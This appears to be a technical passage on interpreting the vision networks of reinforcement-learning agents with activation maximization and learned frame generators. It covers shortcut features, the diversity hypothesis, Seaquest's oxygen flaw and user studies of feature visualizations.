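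The extreme colours are the eight in which red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum, such as black, yellow and magenta. If a target is a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1, maximizing it sets every value with a positive weight to 1 and every value with a negative weight to 0, so only those eight colours can appear, except in pixels with a weight of zero. A third-layer unit is not a plain weighted sum, but the result is the same wherever the gradient keeps its sign throughout a long enough search. This does not explain why the extreme colours don't form a recognizable shape.

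Jitter may explain why the failed images looked like clouds rather than noise. A unit in CoinRun's third convolutional layer has a receptive field of 24 by 24 pixels, by the same calculation as for the DQN. The researchers used jitter of up to 8 pixels for this layer, a third of the receptive field's width. Averaging over such large shifts removes fine patterns, including noise and the edges of small sprites. But smaller jitter didn't reveal any objects either, so noise and clouds may be the same failure with different amounts of smoothing.

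### Features too simple to rebuild a frame

The proposed explanations make different predictions, so some of them can be tested against each other:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The network's features are too simple | Real frames won't reveal units for whole objects either |
| The network relies on pixel shortcuts | Units respond sensibly to real frames, but at least as strongly to patterns that never occur in the game |
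| The gradients are poor | The search ends at a low activation, or improves when it bypasses the early layers |
| The regularizers suit photographs | Regularizers designed for game screens give readable images |

Rupprecht and colleagues argue that the agent's features are too simple to rebuild a meaningful frame. This is plausible for an output unit, because a Q-value in Pong depends mostly on the ball and the paddles, so training does little to make the network represent the rest of the screen. A few Q-values also can't determine 28,224 pixel values.

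However, the network ignoring some pixels would explain missing parts of a frame better than it explains noise. Pixels that don't affect the target keep their starting values until a blur or penalty smooths them out, so the expected image would be a plain screen with a ball and a paddle. A fooling example requires the network to respond strongly to the meaningless pattern itself.

The CoinRun results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks learn only simple features. Using real frames, the researchers found directions in the third convolutional layer that responded to coins, saws and moving enemies, even though activation maximization produced clouds of colour for that layer. The submarine unit in the Atari Zoo likewise responds to a whole object. These networks can evidently tell objects apart, although they may do it by very simple means.

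### Pixel shortcuts

The CoinRun researchers suspect that the game doesn't require much visual ability, and that the network recognizes objects from small configurations of pixels. Such a shortcut works on the narrow range of images in the game, but training doesn't control how it behaves on other images, which are mostly what activation maximization searches.

A made-up example shows how a reliable coin detector could produce a meaningless picture. Suppose a unit subtracts the blue value of a pixel from its red value and activates when the difference is above 0.5:

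| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Red minus blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wall | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Pure red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the game contains only the first four colours, the unit detects coins perfectly. Its dataset examples would all show coins, and a researcher would reasonably call it a coin detector. But the input that activates it most has red at 1 and blue at 0, with any amount of green, so the search could return pure red, orange or yellow. A later unit that adds up this response over many positions would respond most strongly to a large patch of such colours. The patch would contain nothing round, because the first unit detects coins by colour alone.

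The trained CoinRun network made mistakes of this kind during ordinary play. Its estimate of the chance of finishing a level once jumped from 95 to 98 percent because it treated a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin. In another frame, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent when the player's gray-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, resembled a saw. Both errors suggest the network relies on local colour and texture, although two selected frames can't show how often it does so.

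Objects also influenced the network's predictions through very few positions and channels. In one selected frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 percent of the total measured influence. The researchers suggest that small pixel configurations could explain this. If the network recognized an object's whole outline, the object's influence might be spread over more positions.

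Some games allow even simpler shortcuts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) studied a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its 64 by 64 input contains only walls, floor, mouse and cheese, each in its own colour, so the network can tell the mouse from the cheese without recognizing the shape of either.

If the shortcut explanation is right, a search restricted to realistic frames should do much better, because the shortcut and the object occur together in the game. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator of game frames that restricts the search in this way. Its success would fit the shortcut explanation but wouldn't rule out the others, since a generator can also supply detail that the network's features lack.

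If retraining with random sprites removed the shortcuts, it should also have helped, but it didn't. The CoinRun researchers argued that the modified game could still be solved with simple visual shortcuts. This may be true, but the same argument could be used to explain away any failed attempt to make the game more varied. A researcher could test for shortcuts more directly by pasting flat patches or small groups of pixels into real frames and comparing the unit's response with its response to a real coin. If a few coloured pixels activated the unit as strongly as the coin did, that would show that the unit relies on a shortcut.

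### Poor gradients

Alternatively, the network may have a recognizable best input that the search fails to reach. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same units are active and jumps when a unit switches on or off. In a test that maximized the output of a network with random weights, a gradient search with random perturbations had limited results, which *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) attributes to this piecewise linear structure.

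The same paper shows that the gradients of trained game networks contain information about what changes the policy's actions. It reports attacks on policies for two procedurally generated games, CoinRun and FruitBot, using changes of at most 3/255 or 5/255 of the brightness range, or about 1 to 2 percent. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient and keeps the change within a limit, sharply reduced the agents' rewards. The paper's new method reduced them further. These attacks begin from real frames, so a search that begins from noise could still get stuck.

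The CoinRun network's designers also chose its architecture to improve its gradients. They used L2 pooling, which combines the squares of neighbouring values, because its gradients are more continuous than those of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value. They made the pooling regions meet without overlapping to avoid grid patterns in the gradient. GoogLeNet has many more layers and still gives readable images, so depth and rough gradients alone seem unlikely to be the cause.

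The CoinRun researchers suggest a different way early layers could interfere. The gradient of a third-layer unit must pass through the first two layers to reach the pixels. If those layers contain mostly memorized combinations of colours, the search can only activate the third layer by producing such combinations. The unit might respond to a sensible arrangement of parts, but each part would look like a meaningless patch of colour.

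A researcher could test this version by searching for the best second-layer activations instead of the best pixels, limiting them to the range that real frames produce, and then using dataset examples to see what each active channel represents. If the arrangement made sense, the problem would be between the pixels and the second layer, but if it was still disordered, the early layers could not be the only cause. The search would need care because it could find combinations of second-layer activations that no image can produce.

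Agents with a memory pose a further problem. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* that agents coordinate their actions over time and can use the environment itself as a memory. For example, an agent might not need to remember its direction if its position already shows it. The search can't follow gradients through an ordinary game program, and unrealistic images destroy any information the agent has stored in the scene. This could matter for agents that must be studied over long sequences, but it can't explain the clouds in CoinRun, where the network has no memory and responds to one image at a time.

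### Why regularizers rescue images from ImageNet classifiers

The remaining possibility is that the networks are fine and the regularizers are unsuited to games. Rotation and scaling suit photographs better than fixed screens, and a total variation penalty can erase a small object such as a ball. But the CoinRun researchers varied the jitter without relying on rotation or scaling, and Rupprecht and colleagues tried several kinds of smoothing. A regularizer designed for one game, for example one that uses the game's usual background as its reference, could still do better.

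ImageNet classifiers have fooling examples too, so their existence doesn't explain the difference. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) notes that an unrestricted search often gives unreadable patterns on classifiers as well. With classifiers, though, a regularizer is often enough to turn the noise into a recognizable picture.

For a regularizer to do this, a recognizable picture must already excite the unit strongly. The regularizer only has to remove its noisier competitors. A simple model shows how this can work for one network and fail for another. Suppose the search chooses among three inputs, and maximizes the unit's response minus a weight λ times the roughness of the image:

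| Input | Roughness | Response of a classifier unit | Response of a game unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Recognizable object | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Flat patch of colour | 1 | 3 | 14 |

Without a penalty, noise scores highest for both units. For the classifier unit, the object scores highest when λ is between 0.53 and 7, with noise scoring highest below that range and the flat patch above it. The range is wide, so a researcher who tries a few settings will probably get a recognizable picture.

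For the game unit, noise scores highest when λ is below about 0.41, and the flat patch, which gives a cloud of colour, scores highest above that. The object never scores highest at any λ, because the patch is smoother and activates the unit more strongly. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what the researchers saw, and someone could measure the real responses by running a network on all three kinds of input.

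The two units may differ because of what they had to learn. ImageNet contains photographs of each class in different colours, poses and lighting, and many other classes share those colours, so a flat brown patch is poor evidence for one breed of dog. In a game, a sprite often appears in the same few colours each time, so a patch of the right colour can be excellent evidence that the sprite is present. The pixel-shortcut explanation is the most convincing of the four because it also explains why regularizers work on classifiers.

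However, a readable image of a classifier unit is not necessarily a natural input for the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary classifiers process feature visualizations very differently from real images. They also proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only an extremely small set of functions. So regularizers may make an image readable without making it a reliable guide to how the network handles photographs.

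The comparison with GoogLeNet also leaves the cause uncertain, because GoogLeNet has a different architecture, a different task and far more varied training images. A cleaner experiment would train the DQN's three convolutional layers to classify small gray photographs, then run the same search on that network and on one trained on Atari. If only the photograph network gave recognizable patterns, the architecture could not be the cause. If both gave noise, the small network would be a more likely cause.

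### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun researchers generalized their idea about narrow training data into what they call the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. A level of abstraction might be local patterns of colour, whole objects, or relationships among objects.

The argument for the "only if" part is that, without enough variety, a network can memorize particular cases instead of learning a general feature. The "if" part is looser, because a network need not learn to represent something that varies but is irrelevant to the task. The researchers still expect variety to be enough in many cases, since a lack of it is often what prevents a network from generalizing.

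CoinRun seems to fit this idea. The game randomizes the layout of objects, and the network's interpretable features detect objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seem to contain memorized colour combinations. Its overall dynamics follow a few simple rules, and the later layers contain mixtures of objects that are hard to decipher.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained networks on sets of levels of seven different sizes, with two networks for each size. Two researchers then rated eight features in each network, judging whether each feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the predicted chance of success made sense. The table gives the average share of unseen levels that the two networks completed, followed by the range and average of the four ratings.

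| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Every network, including those trained on few levels, completed more than 99 percent of its own training levels. In a network trained on 100 levels, the predicted chance of success rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. The features behind this prediction responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

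The overall trend is large, but the individual ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53 percent of the features interpretable and the other only 9 percent. The average did not rise between 100 and 1,000 levels, even though the networks got better at unseen levels. Most of the change came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. They hid the number of training levels from the raters, but a rater could partly guess it from how smoothly the predictions changed. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

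The raters judged features from real frames and from attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. They did not judge synthesized inputs, which is a more basic limitation for activation maximization. The network that gave clouds of colour was trained on unlimited random levels, so varied levels were not enough to make activation maximization work, even if they made the features easier to interpret in other ways.

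The researchers therefore suggest that too little variety in low-level patterns degrades synthesized inputs for every later layer. But adding random sprites and noise didn't help, so they also suggest measuring variety relative to what the task requires. With this change, the hypothesis fits the failed experiments but is harder to test. Testing it would require a way to predict, before training, how much variety a game needs for the search to produce readable images.

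Trim and Grayston provide a small independent example from a network trained on mazes, which had developed a preference for the top right corner. In its second block of layers, they found maps that responded near the mouse but none that focused on the cheese. They suggest that detecting the cheese was of little use to the network because the cheese appeared in similar places during training. The diversity hypothesis would predict this result, but they note that the low resolution of the maps could also explain it.

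Atari games probably offer less variety than CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) roughly imitated Atari training in one experiment. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, started over after any failure, and rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

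The submarine in Seaquest always looks much the same, but it moves around the water and meets enemies in many arrangements, so recognizing it anywhere is useful for playing the game. Under the diversity hypothesis, a unit could therefore respond to the submarine in a way that is easy to understand in real frames, yet have an unclear synthesized input. The hypothesis would also predict clearer features in games where important objects appear in more places, which researchers could check with the Atari Zoo's networks for 55 games.

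### Adversarial training and recent attempts

If pixel shortcuts are the problem, a possible remedy is adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images designed to cause mistakes so that the network learns to ignore the shortcuts. The CoinRun researchers tried this without success, but only briefly, so a longer or stronger version might still work.

Atari networks are vulnerable to small changes in the image, the weakness that adversarial training addresses. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested agents trained with three learning algorithms on four Atari games and found all of them vulnerable. Agents trained with A3C and TRPO, which learn a policy directly, seemed more resistant than those trained with DQN.

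Korkmaz's later paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), compared the smallest harmful input changes for ordinary and adversarially trained Atari policies. The changes for the adversarially trained policies were more concentrated in low frequencies. An input synthesized for such a network might therefore contain less pixel noise, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier to recognize, because low-frequency patterns can also be clouds of colour.

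Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns that threaten an agent's decisions across many frames. For each frame $s_i$, the method computes the gradient $g_i$ that shows which change in the pixels would most quickly turn the agent away from its chosen action. It then finds the single direction that agrees best with all these gradients:

$$G = \arg\max_{\|z\|=1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z \cdot g_i)^2.$$

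The result has the same size as the input, so it can be displayed as an image. It is related to a synthesized input, but it shows which small change to a real frame has the most effect. Activation maximization can move as far from real frames as its limits allow.

Korkmaz measured how well the direction from one set of frames captured the sensitivity in another, with 1 as the highest score. For separate recordings of normal play, the score was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. In Freeway, nearly the same pattern was the most disruptive in both recordings. This suggests that at least some of the sensitivity comes from lasting properties of the network and the game rather than from the particular frames.

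Adversarially trained networks still had sensitive directions, but these were different ones, with sharper peaks and much larger changes over time. This makes it doubtful that adversarial training alone would give clear synthesized inputs, although neither of Korkmaz's studies tested activation maximization. A direct test would be to train Atari networks with and without adversarial training until they played equally well, then synthesize inputs for both with the same regularizers.

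*Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirtas, Tsampazis and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained without negative weights to make it easier to interpret, since its units can't cancel each other's contributions. The policy was tested on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with only four numbers as input. The approach would not transfer easily to activation maximization on Atari. Without negative weights, brightening a pixel can never lower any action logit, so a white screen would maximize them all. The search would need a different target, such as the difference between two logits.

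The Atari Zoo offers an easier way to test whether robust networks give clearer images. Such and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the agents' observations and found that agents that learn a policy directly, such as A2C, lost a smaller share of their score than agents that estimate Q-values. They caution that the Q-value agents played better without noise, which complicates the comparison. If robustness to noise makes the images clearer, synthesized inputs for A2C should be clearer than those for Ape-X, which estimates Q-values, when both networks play at a similar level. The copies saved at a human-level score would allow this test without new training.

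## Searching within a learned generator of game frames

A researcher can restrict the search to images that look like the game by using a generator, a second network trained on game frames to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a frame. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels. Unlike retraining the policy network in the hope of clearer images, this leaves the network under study unchanged.

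*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of search for image classifiers. Its generator produced images from codes of 4,096 numbers, and many of the results showed one whole object in natural colours. For their own images, Such and colleagues suggested a generator of Atari frames as a promising next step. Rupprecht and colleagues built one, released their results in 2019 and presented them at the ICLR conference in 2020.

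### What changes when the search moves a code

Let G(c) be the frame that the generator draws from code c. The search now maximizes a(G(c)), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial c} = J^\top \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial G}{\partial c}.$$

Each column of J lists how every pixel changes when one code number changes. With 100 code numbers, a small step in the code can move a frame of 7,056 pixels in at most 100 independent directions. If the pixel gradient were pure noise, on average only 1.4 percent of its squared length would lie in those directions, so most of the noise would not affect the image.

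The results also depend on the kind of code. When Nguyen and colleagues used codes that describe each region of a picture separately, the search produced repeated fragments. Codes from a fully connected layer, which describe the whole picture at once, gave coherent objects. The researchers suggest that codes for separate regions don't determine whether the picture as a whole contains one robin or four.

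A generator also changes the result for a unit that relies on a pixel shortcut. For the made-up coin detector, which only compares red with blue, a generator limited to the game's own colours would return a coin instead of a patch of pure red. The coin correctly shows what activates the unit during play, but it hides that the unit ignores shape, which the red patch would have shown.

### Training the generator

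Rupprecht and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which learns to compress frames and draw them again:

1. The agent plays, with a random action about one time in ten, and the researchers record 10,000 frames.
2. An encoder turns each frame into 100 means μ and 100 standard deviations σ.
3. A random draw from these Gaussian distributions gives a code of 100 numbers.
4. A decoder turns the code back into a frame.
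5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce three losses, while the agent's weights stay fixed.

The decoder then serves as the generator. It outputs colour frames to make them easier to view, and a weighted sum of the colour channels converts each frame to grayscale for the agent. The gradient can pass back through this sum to the code. Training took about four hours on one graphics card. If the recording has one frame for every four emulator frames, it covers about 11 minutes of play.

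For a real frame s and its reconstruction ŝ, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat s_i - s_i)^2 + 0.001\,\|A(\hat s) - A(s)\|^2 + 0.0001\,D.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, with a weight for each pixel that depends on the agent's saliency map:

$$w_i = \frac{|\partial \pi/\partial s_i|}{\sum_j |\partial \pi/\partial s_j|}.$$

Here π is the agent's policy output, which for a DQN is the largest Q-value. A pixel therefore gets more weight if changing it would affect that output more. Rupprecht and colleagues computed the gradients with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. They acknowledge that such maps may explain a network poorly, and use them only to decide which pixels the generator should reproduce most accurately. In eight random frames of Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's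 submarine and nearby enemies.

The second term compares the agent's outputs A, such as its Q-values, on the real frame and on the reconstruction. It penalizes a reconstruction that looks right but makes the agent respond differently.

The third term keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. Its measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\big(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\big),$$

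which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. This makes it likely that a random code will decode to a sensible frame, so the search has a reasonable place to start.

A plain autoencoder lacks this third term. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) points out that such an autoencoder's code space is full of "holes", where codes decode to unrealistic frames. The paper's method avoids them with a different kind of autoencoder. It also has a different purpose, which is to help explain one decision by starting from a given frame and moving the code until another action becomes more likely.

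### Why Pong's ball disappears

An ordinary VAE gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose Pong's ball covers two pixels and differs from the background by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the cost of losing the ball with the cost of a slight brightness error everywhere else:

| Error in the reconstruction | Equal weights | 20% of the weight on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ball missing | 0.00007 | 0.05 |
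| All other pixels wrong by 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

With equal weights, leaving out the ball adds less to the loss than a brightness error that a viewer would hardly notice. The Gaussian term adds to the problem, because recording the ball's position takes precise code numbers. A code number with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to D on average, or 0.00023 to the loss. That is already three times the reduction from drawing the ball, and the position needs two coordinates. The loss is therefore lower without the ball. With a fifth of the weight on the ball, drawing it reduces the loss by 0.05, far more than encoding its position adds.

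Rupprecht and colleagues tested their generators by letting the agent play from reconstructions. Each real frame passed through the encoder and decoder before it reached the agent, an arrangement they call "generator goggles". The scores are averages over 20 runs:

| What the agent receives | Pong | Atlantis | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions from a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
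| Reconstructions with saliency weights only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the saliency weights recovered about half of the lost score, and comparing the agent's outputs recovered the rest. This is consistent with the missing ball having caused the loss. The Atlantis agent kept 88 percent of its score even with the plain VAE, so it presumably depends less on fine detail.

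The full method recovered less than half of the original score in Q\*bert. Rupprecht and colleagues don't explain why. In that game, the player changes the colours of cubes on a pyramid, so the important information may be spread over too many places for the code to keep. Whatever the cause, the generator loses something the agent needs, so a generated frame of Q\*bert could look normal and still lack the detail that would most affect the agent's output.

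Even a perfect score on the goggles test wouldn't guarantee that the search returns trustworthy frames. The test and the training losses both use codes that the encoder made from real frames. The search can end at a code far from all of these, where the generator may produce an odd frame that the agent responds to strongly.

### The energy and its objectives

To search for a frame, Rupprecht and colleagues adjust the means and standard deviations of the code by gradient descent. The quantity they minimize is an energy,

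$$E(\mu,\sigma) = T\big(A(G(\mu + \sigma z))\big) + \alpha\, D(\mu,\sigma),$$

where z is random Gaussian noise and T is a function of the agent's outputs that is low when the frame has the desired property. The second term discourages unusual codes, and α sets how strongly. Because the result is a distribution of codes, drawing from it several times gives several frames.

For an agent with Q-values q₁ to qₙ, the objectives use a smooth version of the maximum,

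$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

M(q) is an average that gives more weight to larger values. For Q-values of 1 and 4 with β = 1, it is 3.86, and it approaches 4 as β grows. An ordinary maximum would pass a gradient only to the best action, so the search could switch abruptly from one action to another. The corresponding smooth minimum is m(q) = −M(−q).

| Situation the search looks for | T |
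|---|---|
| Action j has a high value | $-q_j$ |
| Even the best action has a low value | $M(q)$ |
| Even the worst action has a high value | $-m(q)$ |
| The best and worst actions are far apart | $m(q) - M(q)$ |

In the 2019 version of the paper, the last two have the opposite sign, so gradient descent would lower the worst action's value and shrink the gap. The signs here follow its verbal descriptions. Its supplement adds two simpler objectives, maximizing and minimizing the sum of all the Q-values.

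The gap objective finds situations where the choice of action matters, because any reward the agent expects regardless of its action cancels out. In Name This Game, where a diver breathes through an air pipe, it produced frames with the player close to the pipe. In Kung Fu Master, it produced frames with enemies on both sides of a player who had little health left. When the search targeted a single action in another game, it produced a frame with an enemy that the agent could avoid by moving left. Searching over pixels produced no such situations for the same kind of agent.

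### Low oxygen in Seaquest

The best-known result came from maximizing the Q-value of one action at a time in Seaquest. Many of the generated frames showed a low or nearly empty oxygen meter. The only sensible action in that situation was to go up, but such frames also appeared when the Q-values of all the other actions were maximized. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than from collisions with enemies.

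The similarity between the images for different actions is weak evidence on its own, because all the Q-values share a large common part, so their images would tend to look alike for any agent. It is more revealing that a search for high predicted reward produced a submarine about to run out of oxygen.

The generator probably accounts for much of the low oxygen in these images. It learned from recordings of an agent that kept running out of oxygen, so low meters must have been common in its training frames. If the Q-values did not depend on the meter, the frames found by the search would show low oxygen about as often as random frames from the same generator. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their images can't show that the agent prefers low oxygen.

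The conclusion doesn't require a preference for low meters, though. If the agent had learned that an empty meter leads to death, maximizing predicted reward should have pushed the search towards fuller meters, but any such push was evidently too weak to remove the low ones. The saliency maps also support the conclusion, since most of their weight lay on the submarine and nearby enemies.

The agent was trained with a discount factor of 0.95, which may also have contributed to the flaw. With this discount, a reward 20 steps away counts for 36 percent of its value and one 90 steps away for 1 percent, so training gave the agent little incentive to surface before the oxygen was almost gone.

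Rupprecht and colleagues admit that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but argue that a handful of generated ones is much easier to review. This is a fair argument for using the method to find things worth checking, but they confirmed the problem by watching the agent die.

Rupprecht and colleagues also used the objective for a large gap to generate Seaquest frames for an agent trained with ACKTR, an algorithm that learns a policy directly. These frames also showed low oxygen or nearby enemies, but this time they interpreted the low meter as a sign of a critical situation, in which the agent could survive or suffocate. The different objective may justify the different interpretation. But a generator that often draws low meters would produce such frames in both cases, so we can't tell from the frames alone what either agent has learned about oxygen.

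### How much the generator contributes

A realistic frame may owe most of its content to the generator. Suppose the agent's output is simply a weighted sum w · c of the code numbers, and the search maximizes it. The lowest energy is then at

$$\mu = \frac{w}{\alpha}, \qquad \sigma_k = 1 \text{ for every } k.$$

The search has shifted the codes in one direction and left the other 99 exactly as variable as in random frames. Real Q-values are more complicated, but in general, image features that don't affect the objective come from the generator. A smaller α would move the codes further from ordinary frames. The 2019 version doesn't give the value of α, so it is hard to judge how strongly the objective shaped the published images.

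The supplement shows four random samples for each of 44 games, all made with the same settings. Rupprecht and colleagues present it as a strength that the images look reasonable even when the DQN failed to learn a meaningful policy, as in Montezuma's Revenge. But if an agent that has learned almost nothing still gives a convincing frame, the quality of the frame is no evidence of what an agent has learned. They likewise take the ACKTR images, which were about as clear as those for the DQN, as support for the view that their method works with any algorithm, but similar generators would also give similar quality.

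Comparing agents is also harder because each agent needs its own generator. The recorded frames, the saliency weights and the comparison of outputs all depend on the agent. If a DQN and a Rainbow agent gave different images, the cause could be what they respond to, where they usually go in the game, or how well each generator learned. Using one generator for both would remove some of this uncertainty.

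Nguyen and colleagues tested the generator's influence in their classifier study. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs had rearranged quarters for the first network, swapped colour channels for the second, and blur for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the others. Only the target unit had changed, so these differences had to come from the classifier.

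This is good evidence for their generator, which learned from a huge variety of photographs. It is weaker evidence for a generator with 100 code numbers trained on 10,000 frames from a single game, which might be unable to draw a rearranged screen. An Atari version of the experiment could train one agent on normal Seaquest and another on a version with different sprites, and give both the same generator, trained on frames from both versions. If the generated sprites matched each agent's game, the agent must have influenced them.

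### What the recordings leave out

The generator also has no chance to learn patterns that never occur in the agent's usual play. This can affect the conclusions drawn from its frames, as the driving experiments show. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, then searched for situations in which it expected little reward. The 16 generated frames contained cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed a person about to be hit. From this, the researchers inferred that the agent did not recognize the danger of hitting pedestrians. The agent did run people over in a second simulator, where they walked into the road looking at their phones.

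The prediction was right, but the missing frames have two possible causes. The agent may not have learned that pedestrians are dangerous, or the generator may have been unable to produce near-collisions because the recordings it was trained on contained too few. Here both probably result from the same gap in the training data, but one can occur without the other. An agent could learn about a danger early in training and then avoid it so well that it hardly appears in recordings of the agent's final play. The generated frames would leave out the danger, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't learned about it.

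Rupprecht and colleagues reply that their generator can produce new situations. They compared each generated frame with the closest training frame and counted a pixel as different if any of its channels differed by more than 25 percent. On average, a quarter of the pixels differed. More than a fifth differed in 73 percent of the samples, and more than three tenths in 16 percent. This shows the generator wasn't just copying its training frames.

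These figures come from the driving simulator, not Atari, and the measure would work poorly on Atari screens. Moving a sprite of 10 by 5 pixels to a new place changes at most 100 pixels, or 1.4 percent of the frame, but can change the situation entirely. Pixels can also differ because of blur or a small shift in the scenery. A useful baseline would be the distance from newly recorded frames to the same training set. If those frames also differed in a quarter of their pixels, the generated frames would be no more novel than the new recordings.

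For Atari, the evidence is one Seaquest frame generated with the gap objective. Rupprecht and colleagues compared it with the training frame that had the closest score on that objective. The submarine was in a similar situation in both frames, but the enemies were in different places. So the generator can arrange familiar objects in new ways, which is an advantage over choosing from recorded frames, but this doesn't show that it could draw an object or event absent from the recording.

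Dataset examples are the most restricted case, since they can only come from the recording. *Understanding RL Vision*, the study of CoinRun, describes them as a heavily regularized form of feature visualization. A generator allows more variety, but perhaps not much more. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that the generator's images for a classifier unit resembled the nine real images that activated it most strongly, and that later work added noise to the search to increase variety.

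### Hidden units

All the objectives that Rupprecht and colleagues report depend on the agent's outputs. The search could maximize a hidden unit just as easily, but the generator's training preserves only what affects the outputs. In a six-action game, matching six Q-values places few constraints on the 3,136 activations in the third convolutional layer, so a reconstruction could leave the Q-values unchanged and still lose the pattern that a hidden unit responds to.

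A generator for studying hidden units should therefore also match the activations of the layer being studied. Nguyen and colleagues trained their generator in a similar way, by comparing features inside an image classifier. They obtained readable images for hidden units in every layer, including a unit for television screens that also responded to people on television. Human and animal faces came out badly, which they attribute to their method, so an unclear image could still be caused by the generator.

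A full frame also suits a convolutional unit less well than an output. A third-layer unit receives only a window of 36 by 36 pixels, and the generator would fill in the other 82 percent of the frame with whatever usually accompanies that window. A viewer could easily mistake these surroundings for something the unit detects. Cropping the image to the window would avoid this.

Motion is also harder to study. The published Atari images are single frames, and a generator for a standard DQN would have to generate four consistent frames for the input stack. Chiswick and colleagues generated whole sequences of an agent acting in its environment, including sequences that maximize or minimize the activation of one hidden neuron. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a similar system for CoinRun, describes training a recurrent network to simulate the game so that gradients can pass through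 both the agent and the environment.

The draft's simulated sequences were roughly realistic, but most of the agent's individual hidden neurons were still hard to interpret. Combinations of neurons looked more meaningful, although the draft has only the placeholder "XYZ" where it should say what they represent. If the result holds up, it suggests that realistic images are not enough to interpret a neuron that responds to a mixture of things, and that a search in a generator may need to target groups of neurons instead.

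## Testing whether an image describes the network

An image describes a unit well only if it helps to predict the unit's response to other inputs. A readable image isn't enough to show how a unit behaves during play, because it captures only one extreme of the unit's response, and the regularizers or the generator partly determine how that extreme looks. Suppose a unit in a Seaquest network responds with 10 to the submarine, 9 to a diver and 0 to everything else. The search returns a submarine, so a viewer doesn't learn that the unit also responds strongly to divers. Researchers have tested whether such images help to predict unit responses in image classifiers.

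### How well people predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the responses of channels in GoogLeNet. In the main experiment, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. These reference images were either all synthesized or all photographs from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel.

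The ten participants were right in 82 percent of trials with synthesized references and 92 percent with photographs. Without references they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64 percent of trials with synthesized references and 84 percent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

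A second experiment with 23 people gave a wider gap, 72 percent versus 91 percent. With a single reference image, the figures were about 65 and 73 percent. Neither experience with convolutional networks nor choosing channels whose images looked especially clear made a significant difference.

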